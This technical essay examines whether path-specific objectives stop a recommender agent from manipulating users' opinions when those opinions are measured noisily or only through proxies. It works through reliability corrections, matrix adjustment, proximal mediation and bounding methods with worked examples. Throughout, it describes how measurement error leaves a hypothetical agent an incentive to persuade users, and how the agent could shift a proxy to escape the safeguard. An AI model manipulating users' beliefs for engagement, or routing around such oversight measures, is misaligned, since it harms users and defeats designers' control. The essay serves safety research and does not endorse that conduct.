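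Hayes and Lunney (2025), in *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis*, derive the same result for clinical trials. They warn that the estimated direct effect can be zero when the true one is not, or can have the opposite sign. Noise in the outcome causes no such bias, so the recommender's measure of engagement can be noisy.

Their formula uses a different reliability, ρ_M, which covers everyone in the study and so counts the difference between the two groups as true variation. In the notation of the two-feed example,

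apparent direct effect = θ + αβ(1 − ρ_M)/(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variance in answers that the feed explains. The difference matters to anyone who takes a reliability figure from a survey's handbook. Suppose half the users see each feed and opinions have a variance of 1 within each group. A survey with an overall reliability of 0.85 then has a ρ of only 0.74, and the agent persuades. The more strongly a feed moves opinions, the more the overall figure flatters the survey.

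### What the objective removes

The true graph and the designer's graph differ in where they put M*:

- True graph: A → M → Y, A → Y, and M → M*
- Designer's graph: A → M* → Y, and A → Y

In the true graph no arrow leaves M*, because a survey answer does not make anyone read more posts. The designer's graph has an arrow from M* to Y because answers predict engagement. The equation fitted to that graph is

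Y = (θ + r)A + ρβM* + noise

Cutting the arrow from A to M* removes the agent's incentive on M* in this model. The direct edge from A to Y remains, with a coefficient of −1 + r. The designer's graph never included the path through M, and the permitted edge from A to Y now includes the part of that path's effect that the survey misses.

In the linear example, a wrong forecast of the default opinion does not change the choice of feed, but measurement noise changes the coefficient on the feed itself. The error resembles the one in Armstrong and Gorman's flashy mace case, except that here the data determine how much engagement to attribute to opinion, and the resulting weight is 2ρ instead of 2.

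Epidemiologists derived the formula for people who analyse studies, and Farquhar and colleagues give no formula for noise, so applying the epidemiologists' formula to agents is an inference from the two literatures. The inference should hold where the designer or the agent learns the model behind the objective from records of feeds, survey answers and engagement. The formula does not apply where training takes M directly from a simulator, as in both experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, because ρ is then 1 by construction.

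### Opinions recorded as yes or no

Many records of opinion are labels instead of scores. Suppose a classifier marks each user as sympathetic to the promoted views or not. Its sensitivity is the share of sympathetic users it marks as sympathetic, and its specificity is the share of other users it marks as unsympathetic. Suppose also that 30% of users are sympathetic on the neutral feed and 70% on the persuasive one, and that sympathetic users stay ten minutes longer than others. The effect through opinion is again four minutes, and the direct effect is still −1.

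A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is not accurate enough to stop the agent from persuading users. Among users it labels unsympathetic, about 5% are sympathetic on the neutral feed and 21% on the persuasive feed. Pearl's formula for the direct effect compares users with the same label, so it compares groups with different opinions. It gives an estimate of +0.6 minutes, which leads the agent to choose the persuasive feed. When sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the estimate is −0.13 minutes and the agent stays with the neutral feed. The switch happens a little above 94%. The squared correlation between label and opinion among users on the persuasive feed plays the role of ρ here, and it is only 0.60 for the 90% classifier.

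Schuler and colleagues summarise a general result that Ogburn and VanderWeele proved for this case in 2012. With a single binary mediator and nondifferential error, the apparent indirect effect will generally lie between zero and the true indirect effect, and the apparent direct effect between the true direct effect and the total effect. The result does not require a linear model. It also holds when the action and mediator interact, and a related proof shows why. In *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011) show that adjusting for a misclassified binary variable gives an answer between the unadjusted and the true effect whenever one averages over the people who did not receive the treatment. Pearl's formula for the natural direct effect averages in this way, over the opinions on the default feed.

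The usefulness of such a bracket for a safety guarantee depends on whether it contains zero. If persuasion lowered engagement overall as well as directly, every value in the bracket would be negative, and no amount of noise could make the agent persuade. In the two-feed example, the bracket runs from −1 to +3, so the theorem implies only that protecting the label biases the agent less than protecting nothing. The agent may still make the same choice as an unprotected one.

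Blakely, McKenzie and Carter (2013), in *Misclassification of the mediator matters when estimating indirect effects*, simulated how large the error gets. They measured effects as odds ratios and calculated the percentage of the excess over 1 that disappears after adjusting for the mediator. In their main example, the exposure has a direct odds ratio of 2, and the mediator has odds ratios of 5 with both exposure and outcome. The mediator truly explains 52% of the association, but appears to explain 9% when it is measured with 70% sensitivity and specificity.

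Even when better records raised both rates to 95%, the percentage was about a fifth too low if half the people without the outcome had the mediator, and about a third too low if only one of them had it for every ten who did not. Errors in recording the exposure hardly changed the percentage in most of the simulations, and they should be less of a concern for a recommender, which knows exactly which feed it showed.

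Blakely and colleagues also compared this error with the one that had mostly worried mediation researchers, an unrecorded common cause of mediator and outcome. A common cause with odds ratios of 2 for both barely changed the direct effect. The odds ratios had to be about 5 to change it as much as the misclassification did in their simulations. Odds ratios can change on adjustment even without mediation, but Blakely and colleagues repeated the calculation with risk differences and reached a similar conclusion.

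### Direct effects that do not exist

Even if the whole effect of a feed runs through opinion, a large direct effect in the fitted model does not reveal that opinion was mismeasured. *The trouble with triples* (Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill, 2023) explains why, using an example from genetics. X is a genetic variant, M the amount of a transcript (the RNA copy of a gene) and Y the amount of a protein or another trait. The variant may act on Y only through M, on M and Y separately, or on M only through Y. Each of these structures predicts a particular pattern in the three correlations. Measurement error in the variable that links the other two removes that pattern, and the data then fit partial mediation, in which X affects Y both directly and through M. The likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a model, can be the same for partial mediation as for the true structure with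 measurement error.

They simulated 100,000 data sets for each structure and used a standard method to select the most probable one. With 200 observations, it selected the correct structure 41% of the time and partial mediation about 38% of the time. With 5,000 observations, it selected partial mediation in up to 88% of cases. Even when the recorded mediator correlated at 0.95 with the true one, the method selected full mediation in only a quarter of the large data sets and partial mediation in the rest. Larger samples therefore make the method more likely to find a direct effect that does not exist.

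The same thing seems to happen outside simulations. Gastonguay and colleagues used liver samples from two populations of mice to study cases where a variant near a gene affects both the gene's transcript and its protein. In these cases, the transcript should usually carry the variant's effect to the protein. The method classified 16% of 2,023 cases in one population and 5% of 967 in the other as full mediation. It classified 46% and 35% as partial mediation, in which the variant also affects the protein directly. Some of those direct effects may be real, but the researchers expect that many come from noise in the transcript data.

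For the recommender, noise in measured opinion is more likely to make an indirect effect look direct than the reverse. If opinion had no influence on engagement, the feed would link the other two variables, and because the recommender records the feed without error, the data would correctly show that opinion has no effect. In the mouse data, where genotypes were accurate, the method recognised 87% of the cases in which a variant was expected to act separately on a transcript and a protein. But if the feed affects engagement only by changing opinions, opinion links the other two, and noise in measuring it makes the feed appear to have a direct effect that does not exist.

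Only imprecision leaves part of the path open. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data*, another genetics paper, finds that changing a variable's scale does no harm by itself. A survey protects users equally well whether it reports opinion from 0 to 100 or from −2 to 2.

### When the direction is hard to predict

With one mediator, linear effects and nondifferential error, the apparent direct effect always moves towards the total effect, so it can fall as well as rise. Suppose an informative feed is pleasant to read (θ = 1) but makes users less attached to the service's favourite topics, which reduces their time on the service by four minutes (αβ = −4). An agent that counted only the true direct effect would show the feed. If the mediator is measured with a reliability below 0.75, the apparent direct effect is negative and the agent withholds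 the feed, because part of its reward comes from keeping opinions where they are.

Interactions change the size of the error. If the equation for engagement includes the interaction term γAM, the residual path effect becomes (1 − ρ)α(β + γ), again for normally distributed opinions and errors. With γ = 0.5, the agent starts to persuade at a reliability of 0.8 instead of 0.75. The direction of the error is still predictable if the designer averages over opinions on the default feed. If the designer instead averages over the opinions of all users, whichever feed they saw, the direction may not be predictable when opinion raises engagement on one feed and lowers it on the other.

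The problem can be much worse for variables with more than two categories. Suppose 20% of users are enthusiasts, 60% are indifferent and 20% are opponents on a neutral feed, while the shares on a polarising feed are 40%, 20% and 40%. Enthusiasts stay six minutes longer than indifferent users and opponents six minutes less, so the changes in opinion have no net effect on average engagement. The polarising feed's total effect is therefore the same as its direct effect, −1 minute, and an ordinary engagement-maximising agent would not choose it.

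The designer now protects opinion, using a tool that identifies every opponent but cannot tell enthusiasts from indifferent users. Compared with an indifferent user on the neutral feed, unflagged users on the polarising feed average 3 minutes more and flagged users 7 minutes less. Weighting these differences by the shares of unflagged and flagged users on the neutral feed gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = +1 minute. The agent therefore shows the polarising feed, which it would not have done if the designer had protected nothing. The tool's error does not depend on the feed, but the tool controls only for the part of the change in opinion that lowers engagement and leaves the part that raises it in the objective.

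When there are several mediators, the fitted model can also attribute the missing effect to another one. Suppose the designer uses a noisy survey to protect opinion and permits the agent to build loyalty, which the service records accurately. If loyal users also tend to hold the promoted views, the model attributes to loyalty some of the engagement that opinion produces. The agent then overvalues loyalty, and the error is on a path that looks legitimate to the designer. Hayes, Allison and Alexander, in *Errors-in-Variables Regression as a Viable Approach to Mediation Analysis*, note that noise can inflate or shrink an estimate in such models, depending on which variables are noisy and how noisy they are.

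### Noise in a common cause

Designers often have to work from logs in which nobody assigned feeds at random. An earlier recommender may have sent the persuasive feed to users who were already keen on politics, and such users would read more on any feed. Prior interest is then a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, and the designer has to adjust for it before estimating any effect of the feed. The record of prior interest will be noisy too. (A confounder that nobody recorded at all is a harder problem.)

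The arithmetic for confounders is much the same as for mediators, which is why Blakely and colleagues had suspected their result. Adjusting for a noisy record of a confounder usually removes part of the bias. In 1980 the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued that for two-valued confounders the adjusted effect always lies between the unadjusted effect and the true one, and researchers cited his claim for three decades without a proof.

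Ogburn and VanderWeele proved it under monotonicity, meaning that the confounder shifts the outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated people. In their counterexample without monotonicity, the true risk ratio is 1.246, the unadjusted ratio is 1.244, and adjusting for a record of the confounder with perfect sensitivity and 75% specificity gives 1.203. The differences are small, but adjustment makes the estimate worse. A more accurate record can also give a less accurate estimate. In the same example, the adjusted odds ratio moves steadily closer to the true value as sensitivity falls from 100% to 68%, where the two are equal.

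Ogburn and VanderWeele thought that monotonicity in the recorded variable would not guarantee monotonicity in the true, unobserved confounder. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that it does when both variables are binary, so a designer can check the condition on the data. In 10,000 randomly generated models, about half met the condition, and in 94% the adjusted effect lay between the unadjusted effect and the true one. It was typically closer to the unadjusted effect, especially when the record was poor. Random models don't show how often these results would hold for real confounders.

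Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, extend the result to ordered and continuous variables. They require three things besides nondifferential error:

- The expected outcome rises (or falls) steadily with the confounder in both treatment groups.
- The chance of treatment also rises or falls steadily with it.
- Higher values of the record go with higher values of the confounder, in a precise sense that many common kinds of noise satisfy.

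Normally distributed noise qualifies, as does sorting ages or incomes into bands, but unordered categories do not. The polarising feed shows why the second requirement matters in the parallel case of a mediator, because enthusiasts and opponents are both more common on that feed than indifferent people.

When other variables are noisy too, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) use three studies of heart disease to show that random error in an exposure, a confounder or both can make estimates too high or too low.

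### Correcting for a known reliability

One reply is that a known error can be corrected. In the two-feed example, a designer who knows that ρ is 0.7 can divide the apparent indirect effect of 2.8 by 0.7 to get the true indirect effect, 4. Subtracting this from the total effect of 3 gives a true direct effect of −1, so the agent shows the neutral feed.

The general version is errors-in-variables regression. Random error inflates the variance of the noisy variable but does not change its covariances with other variables. The method subtracts the inflated part, which is (1 − ρ_M) times the observed variance, and then runs an ordinary regression. Hayes and colleagues report that this method recovered the true effects in a small simulation, while ordinary regression gave biased estimates. In one of their examples, 171 people looked at pictures of nature or of cities and then rated their mood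 and how authentic they felt. After the correction, more of the pictures' effect ran through mood and less of it was direct, even though the mood scale had a high reliability of 0.91.

Few researchers make the correction. Hayes and colleagues found 84 articles with a mediation analysis in *Psychological Science* between 2020 and 2025. All reported the reliability of their measures, but only two accounted for it. Designers who learn mediation analysis from published examples will probably ignore it too.

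The reply is sound, but the designer now needs an accurate estimate of the record's reliability instead of an accurate record. If the true reliability is ρ and the designer assumes ρ̂, the corrected direct effect in the example is 3 − 4ρ/ρ̂, and the agent persuades when ρ/ρ̂ is below 0.75. A survey with a true reliability of 0.6 is safe if the designer assumes 0.75, and unsafe if the designer assumes 0.85. The example allows a fairly large error, but the margin would be smaller if the path through opinion were more profitable.

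The correction also assumes that the errors are independent of the true opinion, the feed and one another, and that the reliability was estimated in people like the users. Reliability estimates often exist for educational and psychological tests. For self-reported drug use, Schuler and colleagues point out, everyone agrees that there are errors, but their distribution is generally unknown, which makes direct correction impossible. They also report an argument for leaving estimates uncorrected because corrected ones vary more from sample to sample, so a biased estimate may detect an indirect effect more often. That may suit a psychologist who wants to know whether an effect exists, but it is less attractive for a designer, because in the two-feed example the uncorrected error always favours persuasion.

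For two-valued mediators, the corrections usually need known values for sensitivity and specificity. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) estimates both from the data, without any correctly labelled cases. It uses a variable that affects how often the label is wrong, as the length of a user's comments might affect the error rate of an opinion classifier. The method relies on a specified model of how the errors arise, and sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1, so the label must be better than a random guess. *Robust Estimation of Pure/Natural Direct Effects with Mediator Measurement Error* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Lin, 2012) proposes an estimator that needs neither correctly measured cases nor repeated measurements. Gastonguay and colleagues showed that three correlations fit several structures equally well,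 so any method of this kind needs further variables, assumptions about the form of the effects, or other information.

None of these corrections helps if the record measures the wrong thing. Hayes and colleagues say that they deal with random error, not with whether a scale measures what its users claim. *Causation, mediation and explanation* counts picking the wrong variable as a form of misclassification. The follow list, for example, has a measured reliability close to 1, because a program that reads it twice gets the same answer. The correction therefore changes almost nothing, and the agent could keep most of the four minutes it gains through persuasion.

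## The view that several imperfect measurements can restore the guarantee

Reading the follow list twice repeats its errors, because both readings contain the same friends and football clubs. A survey of opinion has different errors. If users who follow more of the promoted accounts also score higher on the survey, that is probably because both measurements reflect opinion, and the strength of the correlation shows how much of the list reflects it. On this view, the designer can work out the direct effect without observing M, by using how several imperfect measurements with unrelated errors vary together.

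### Known error rates

One measurement is enough if the designer knows how often it is wrong. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and flags 45% of users as sympathetic to the promoted views. If p is the true share, the flagged group consists of 90% of the sympathetic users and 20% of the others:

0.45 = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

p = (0.45 − 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.7 ≈ 0.36

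So about 36% of users are sympathetic, although the designer still cannot tell which ones.

Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, applies the same step to a whole probability distribution, adapting a method from Greenland and Lash. Let W be the recorded label. If its errors are nondifferential, then

P(a, w, y) = Σ_m P(w | m) · P(a, m, y)

For each feed a and engagement level y, the error rates P(w | m) form a matrix that turns the true probabilities into the recorded ones. Multiplying the recorded probabilities by the inverse of that matrix recovers the true ones. Pearl uses this "matrix adjustment" for a confounder, but it works equally well for a mediator, because the recovered distribution is all that the formula for the natural direct effect requires. With the classifier that had 90% sensitivity and specificity, the estimated direct effect of persuasion was +0.6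 minutes. After matrix adjustment the estimate is −1, and the agent shows the neutral feed.

The method uses the chance of a label given the opinion, rather than the chance of an opinion given the label, because Pearl considers the first more likely to carry over from one population to another. For example, the classifier's sensitivity is 90% on both feeds, but the share of sympathetic users among those it labels unsympathetic depends on the feed. If the error rates differ between feeds, the designer can use a separate matrix for each, but must know both sets of rates.

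Pearl warns that accurate measurement is still necessary. For a two-valued variable, the inverse matrix contains the factor 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), which multiplies every sampling error. With 1,000 users, the 45% in the example has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 raises this to 2.2 points. If sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.1, the same error would grow to 16 points. If they added up to exactly 1, sympathetic and unsympathetic users would be equally likely to get the flag, so the flag would contain no information and the matrix would have no inverse.

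Mistakes about the error rates grow in the same way. If the true share is still 36%, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5 flags about 54% of users. A designer who believes the specificity is 0.55 computes a share of 57%. One who believes it is 0.45 gets −29% and can at least tell that the assumed rates are wrong. Even with a good classifier, the margin for error can be small. If the recommender's designer believes the classifier is 96% accurate when it is 90% accurate, the corrected direct effect is +0.1 minutes and the agent persuades users.

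Researchers usually learn the error rates by retesting some people with a method that makes no errors. No such method exists for opinions, and a designer who knows the rates only roughly can compute a range at best.

### A second measurement in place of the error rates

Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 that a second measurement can sometimes replace the retest. They considered a hidden confounder, such as a user's prior interest in politics, with two proxies Z and W that are independent of each other among people with the same level of interest. Under certain conditions, one can calculate the error rates from how the proxies vary with each other and with the outcome, then use matrix adjustment to recover the causal effect.

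Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, found that the analyst can skip the error rates altogether. In the notation used here, their formula for a confounder with a fixed number of categories is

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | Z, a) · P(W | Z, a)⁻¹ · P(W)

The first term is a row of probabilities, one for each value of Z, the second is an inverse matrix, and the third is a column with the overall frequency of each value of W. All three involve only recorded variables. The unknown error rates appear in the derivation but cancel out, so the method still works when W affects the outcome directly. In that case the data generally do not determine the error rates, and the earlier method fails. Two proxies are enough to recover the causal effect, although recovering the complete hidden structure takes three independent ones.

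Each proxy must have at least as many categories as the confounder, and the matrix in the middle must have an inverse. For two-valued variables, this means Z and W must be correlated among users on each feed. If the correlation is weak, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so it has the same instability as matrix adjustment. Statisticians have since developed the idea into a general approach called proximal causal inference.

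### A mediator that nobody observes

Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, extend the approach from confounders to mediators, which is the case a designer of path-specific objectives faces. They keep the usual assumptions of mediation analysis, including the absence of hidden confounders, but let M be entirely unobserved. In its place they require two proxies that satisfy two independence conditions:

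- Y ⊥ Z | A, M. Among users with the same feed and the same opinion, Z says nothing more about engagement.
- W ⊥ (A, Z) | M. Among users with the same opinion, W is unrelated both to the feed they saw and to Z.

The conditions allow the feed to influence proxy Z directly, for instance by changing how users answer a survey, but any influence on proxy W must come through changes in opinions. They also allow W, but not Z, to affect engagement.

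Z must also satisfy a completeness condition, meaning that it must vary enough with opinion to reflect every difference in opinion. Formally, if a function of opinion averages zero among users at every value of Z, that function must be zero everywhere.

The last ingredient is a bridge function h, which converts a score on W into minutes of engagement on feed a. The analyst looks for a function that satisfies

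E[Y | Z, a] = E[h_a(W) | Z, a]

for every value of Z. Given such a function, and leaving out background characteristics of the users, the main theorem states that

E[Y(a, M(ā))] = Σ_w h_a(w) · P(w | ā)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Both sides of the bridge equation are averages over the opinions of users with a given Z. By the independence conditions, the left side averages E[Y | a, m] and the right side averages E[h_a(W) | m], with the same weights.
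2. The averages agree at every value of Z, so by completeness the two functions agree at every opinion m.
3. W depends on opinion in the same way on both feeds. Averaging h_a(W) over users on the default feed therefore gives the engagement that feed a would produce with default opinions.

In the two-feed recommender, suppose Z and W are two surveys with independent errors, each with a reliability of 0.5. Among users on the persuasive feed, an extra point on Z predicts one more minute of engagement and half a point more on W. The noise in Z halves both numbers, so their ratio is still correct, and a point of W corresponds to two minutes of engagement. These users average three minutes of engagement (relative to the neutral feed) and score 2 on W, which gives h(w) = −1 + 2w. W averages 0 on the neutral feed, so the direct effect of persuasion is −1, which is the true value. The designer can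 find this without knowing the reliability of either survey. Using only one survey with no correction would have given an estimate of +1.

W can be on a different scale from opinion, and need not even be an attempt to measure it. It could be a behaviour that decreases as attachment rises, as long as it met the conditions. This is an advantage over correcting for a known reliability, which cannot help when a record consistently measures the wrong thing.

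Ghassami and colleagues also derive a second method, which uses Z to reweight users on feed a so that their opinions have the same distribution as on the default feed. They combine the two methods into an estimator that stays accurate when some of its parts are wrong. In simulations with a single hidden mediator and 4,000 to 8,000 observations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 96% to 97% of the time. With a two-dimensional mediator and five background variables, coverage was still high, but the intervals were seven to eight times as wide. Opinions probably have many more than two dimensions, so the estimator could need a lot of data, even for a large service.

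### The link to an agent's objective

The quantity in the theorem, E[Y(a, M(ā))], is also the one-step path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues. This link is an inference from the two papers, since Ghassami and colleagues do not discuss AI agents and Farquhar and colleagues do not use proxies. It needs no new mathematics if the decision has a single step.

The link means that the designer doesn't need to know users' opinions, a requirement that seemed to rule out the guarantee for opinions. The theorem requires only two proxies and an average over users. The resulting score also excludes the agent's own effect on W, because it uses the scores that users would have on the default feed. If all the conditions hold, the residual path effect is zero instead of (1 − ρ)αβ.

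Proxies do not restore the guarantee when the logs lack the necessary variation. Ghassami and colleagues assume that every opinion can occur on every feed. Armstrong and Gorman's objection concerned cases where this assumption fails, as when the persuasive feed gives every user the same opinion. Two proxies would at least let the designer detect the simplest such case. If opinions do not vary among users on the same feed, Z and W vary there only through independent noise, so they will be uncorrelated.

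### Objectives over several steps

In a recommender that plans ahead, users' loyalty is again a recanting witness. The theorem on hidden mediators assumes there is no such variable. Two papers from 2026 use proxies to handle it, and each addresses part of the designer's problem.

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) covers the case where the recanting witness itself is unobserved. In the recommender, loyalty would be hidden but have two proxies, and opinion would be recorded. The method estimates the effect of the feed on engagement that passes through opinion but not loyalty. It holds loyalty at its default value everywhere, so loyalty never has to take two values at once. This requires two bridge functions, the second built on the first. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect in 93.0%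 of runs in one set-up and 91.7% in the other. Treating the proxies as if they were the hidden variable reduced coverage to between 21% and 34%.

This is the wrong effect for a designer who wants to protect opinion over time. In a linear model, subtracting this effect from the total would remove the engagement that a post earns by changing an opinion directly. The agent would still earn engagement from making users loyal, bringing them back and changing their opinions later. Wu and colleagues also need an accurate record of the later mediator, here opinion, and leave the case where it is hidden to future research.

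*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (Zhang, Shan and Li, 2026) changes the counterfactual. It studies interventional effects, which replace M(ā) with G(ā), a random draw from the opinions that similar users would hold on the default feed. The expression E[Y(a, G(ā))] therefore does not depend on what the same person would have thought in another world. Loyalty still develops as it would under feed a, so the expression includes engagement from loyalty but excludes everything that passes through opinion. The draw does not depend on the agent's action, so an objective built on it should remove the control incentive on opinion just as the original does. (This is again an inference, since the paper is about people, not agents.) One drawback is that the draw ignores each user's own loyalty, and so pairs some loyal users with opinions that loyal users rarely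 hold.

This method uses proxies in place of the hidden loyalty, and it again requires opinion to be recorded. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the main estimator's coverage was 95% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues leave to later research settings where treatments, mediators and hidden confounders change repeatedly over time, so the method does not yet cover a recommender that plans a month of posts.

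| Route from today's feed to later engagement | Should it count? | What the proxy methods can do |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | Yes | Ghassami and colleagues isolate it if the designer protects loyalty as well as opinion and has rich enough proxies for both |
| Through opinion only | No | Wu and colleagues isolate it if opinion is on record |
| Through loyalty only | Yes | Zhang and colleagues can keep it, in the interventional version, if opinion is on record |
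| Through loyalty and then opinion | No | Zhang and colleagues can exclude it under the same conditions |

A designer with no record of opinion can use only the first row. If the designer also protects loyalty, opinion and loyalty together form one larger mediator, which the theorem on hidden mediators allows. The agent then gets no reward for building loyalty by serving people well.

### What the data can confirm

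Miao and colleagues point out that an analyst can check the condition on their matrix because it involves only recorded variables, but the check assumes that the analyst knows how many categories the hidden variable has. In the polarising feed example, two tools that identify only the opponents would agree perfectly on every feed and pass the check for a two-valued variable, but the estimated direct effect would still be +1 minute instead of −1.

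The independence conditions are harder to check, because they concern people who share the same value of an unobserved variable. Dukes, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023), in *Proximal mediation analysis*, call conditions of this kind generally untestable, though they consider the existence of a bridge function potentially verifiable. Their method has an observed mediator and a hidden confounder, but its proxies have to meet similar requirements.

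Even when the conditions hold, weak proxies make the results too imprecise to be useful. In one simulation by Dukes and colleagues, the median width of the 95% interval rose from 0.5 to 18 when W was almost unrelated to the hidden variable. A designer would notice intervals this wide, but might miss that an agent trained on the central estimate is acting on noise.

With more than two measurements, a designer can try different pairs and compare the answers. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (Kottler and Cochran, 2026) did this with 7,081 emergency visits by older patients with chest pain, to test whether admission to hospital changed the risk of death or readmission within 30 days. It used eight proxies for the patients' underlying health, including heart rate and blood pressure. Proximal estimates of the increase in risk ranged from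 4.4 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on which four proxies served as Z and which four as W, and the records give no way to tell which split is right. The paper's own method avoids the split by extracting common factors from all the proxies. It estimated a decrease of 2.1 points, with an interval from −19.2 to +10.9.

Agreement between pairs of proxies is weaker evidence than disagreement. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to racial differences in life satisfaction, with discrimination as the mediator and socioeconomic status as the hidden variable. In the more flexible of their two analyses, four pairs of proxies gave nearly the same direct effect, between −0.29 and −0.31 on a seven-point scale. But each pair combined one parent's education (the mother's or the father's) with one measure of wealth (total or excluding housing). These measures are so similar that if one violated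 a condition, its counterpart probably did too.

### Two signals from one neural network

The easiest way to obtain two proxies, W and Z, would be to read both from one neural network, for instance by training two small classifiers on the activations of different layers. Their errors would probably not be independent. If the network represents sarcasm as agreement, a sarcastic user looks sympathetic in both proxies, so W and Z are related even among users with the same opinion.

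The two-feed example shows what shared errors do. Suppose each signal is the sum of the opinion, an error common to both signals and an error of its own. The two-proxy method removes the separate errors completely, but it treats the common error as part of the opinion. The estimated direct effect is

θ + (1 − κ)αβ

where κ is the variance of opinion among users on the same feed, divided by the combined variance of opinion and the common error. This is the formula for a single noisy survey with κ in place of ρ. The agent persuades once κ falls below 0.75, which happens when the common error has more than a third of the variance of opinion. Adding a third or tenth signal with the same common error would not help.

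Two signals from one network can count as separate proxies only if their errors are unrelated. Using different layers or random seeds gives little reason to expect this, because the signals still depend on the same input and often on the same training labels. High agreement between the signals doesn't show that their errors are unrelated either, since a large shared error also produces agreement. A survey and a network reading are more likely to have unrelated errors, unless the network was trained to predict the survey's answers.

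### The action must reach W only through M

With an agent, the condition most likely to fail is the part of W ⊥ (A, Z) | M that concerns the action. In the recommender example, it requires that the feed change W only by changing opinions. The method needs this condition because it learns the bridge function on one feed and applies that function to scores from the other.

Even small violations of the assumptions can make the proximal estimate worse than ordinary regression. Dukes and colleagues ran a simulation in which the treatment moved W directly by 0.2, when the random noise in W had a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary regression, which ignored the hidden confounder, was off by 0.26 on average. The proximal estimate was off by 0.34 in the opposite direction, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 37% of the time. In a similar test, they let Z affect the outcome directly,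 and the proximal estimate was again somewhat worse than ordinary regression. The errors may differ in size when the hidden variable is a mediator, but the two-feed example has a similar problem. If the persuasive feed shifts answers on W by δ points beyond its effect on opinion, the estimated direct effect becomes −1 − 2δ. An upward shift makes the agent more reluctant to persuade. But if opinions rise by two points and answers by only 1.4, because the feed leads users to describe themselves as moderate, the estimate is +0.2 and the agent persuades.

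Researchers often have to defend this condition by argument alone. Wu and colleagues apply their method to American high schools, with the college preparatory track as the treatment and traits such as self-discipline as the hidden variable. Their W consists of suspensions, fights and arrests, which they assume the track does not affect directly. But a school might be slower to suspend pupils on the college track, whatever their self-discipline, and researchers could not detect this from the data.

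Zhang and colleagues can drop the requirement because they average the bridge function over W on the same feed where they learned it. But their proxies stand in for loyalty, and the approach needs opinion itself to be recorded.

The follow list cannot serve as either W or Z. The feed must affect W only through opinion, but people follow accounts because a feed shows them. Z must have no effect on engagement, but the follow list determines which posts are available to read. A survey inside the app could serve as Z, since the feed is allowed to influence Z. For W, the designer needs a measurement that the agent is less able to influence, such as interviews that another organisation conducts away from the service. Even these would fail if the feed changed what users are willing to tell an interviewer, and an agent choosing among thousands of feeds may find one that does.

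## The view that the error should be bounded and the agent should hold back

The two-proxy methods estimate the direct effect as a single number, which can be wrong by an unknown amount if the feed affects a proxy by any route other than opinion. A more cautious designer would instead compute a range that contains the direct effect under assumptions the designer can defend. The agent may then depart from the default action only if the whole range lies above zero.

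In the two-feed example, suppose the designer knows that the survey's reliability is between 0.6 and 0.9. The true value is 0.7, so the apparent indirect effect is 2.8 minutes. Dividing by 0.9 and by 0.6 puts the true indirect effect between 3.1 and 4.7 minutes. Subtracting these from the total effect of 3 puts the direct effect between −1.7 and −0.1. Every value in this range is negative, so the agent shows the neutral feed. If the designer knows only that the reliability is between 0.6 and 1, the range becomes −1.7 to +0.2. The agent still shows the neutral feed, because the direct effect could be positive or negative.

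If the range contains the true direct effect and its lower end is above zero, the true direct effect is also above zero, so the agent cannot choose a feed that raises engagement only by changing opinions. The rule also handles Armstrong and Gorman's objection about data that lack the necessary variation. Those data were consistent with a direct effect of 3 − 2b for any b, where b is the engagement gained per point of opinion. If the designer assumes only that b lies between 0 and 3, the range is −3 to +3, and the agent declines the feed.

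With more than two feeds, the agent also has to rank those that pass. Suppose feed B earns 2 minutes directly and doesn't affect opinion, while feed C earns 1.5 minutes directly and 4 through opinion. With a reliability of 0.8, C appears to earn 2.3 minutes directly, so an agent that ranked feeds by their estimates would choose it. If the designer knows only that the reliability is at least 0.7, C's direct effect could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.3 minutes, while B's is exactly 2, so an agent that ranked feeds by the lower end of the range would choose B.

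### A range from a single proxy

With two suitable proxies, the designer can find the bridge function h, which converts a proxy score into minutes of engagement. Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, work out what remains when there is one proxy, W, and no way to find h. They keep the usual assumptions of mediation analysis, including the absence of hidden confounders, and add two about the proxy:

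- W ⊥ A | M. The feed affects W only by changing opinions.
- Some function h, never negative, satisfies E[Y | A = 1, M] = E[h(W) | M].

The function only has to exist. They drop the completeness condition, which required the proxies to reflect every difference in opinion. If engagement is never negative, and leaving out background characteristics of the users, their theorem states that

E[Y | A = 1] · min R(w) ≤ E[Y(1, M(0))] ≤ E[Y | A = 1] · max R(w)

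where R(w) = P(w | A = 0) / P(w | A = 1) compares how common the score w is on the two feeds. Any known limits on engagement can narrow the range further.

The proof starts from the average of h(W) over users on the neutral feed, which a designer who knew h would compute. That average equals the sum of h(w) · R(w) · P(w | A = 1) over all scores. Because h is never negative, replacing R(w) with its smallest value can only lower the sum, and replacing it with its largest can only raise it. Factoring out that constant leaves the average of h(W) on the persuasive feed, which equals the average engagement there. The designer can observe that engagement directly.

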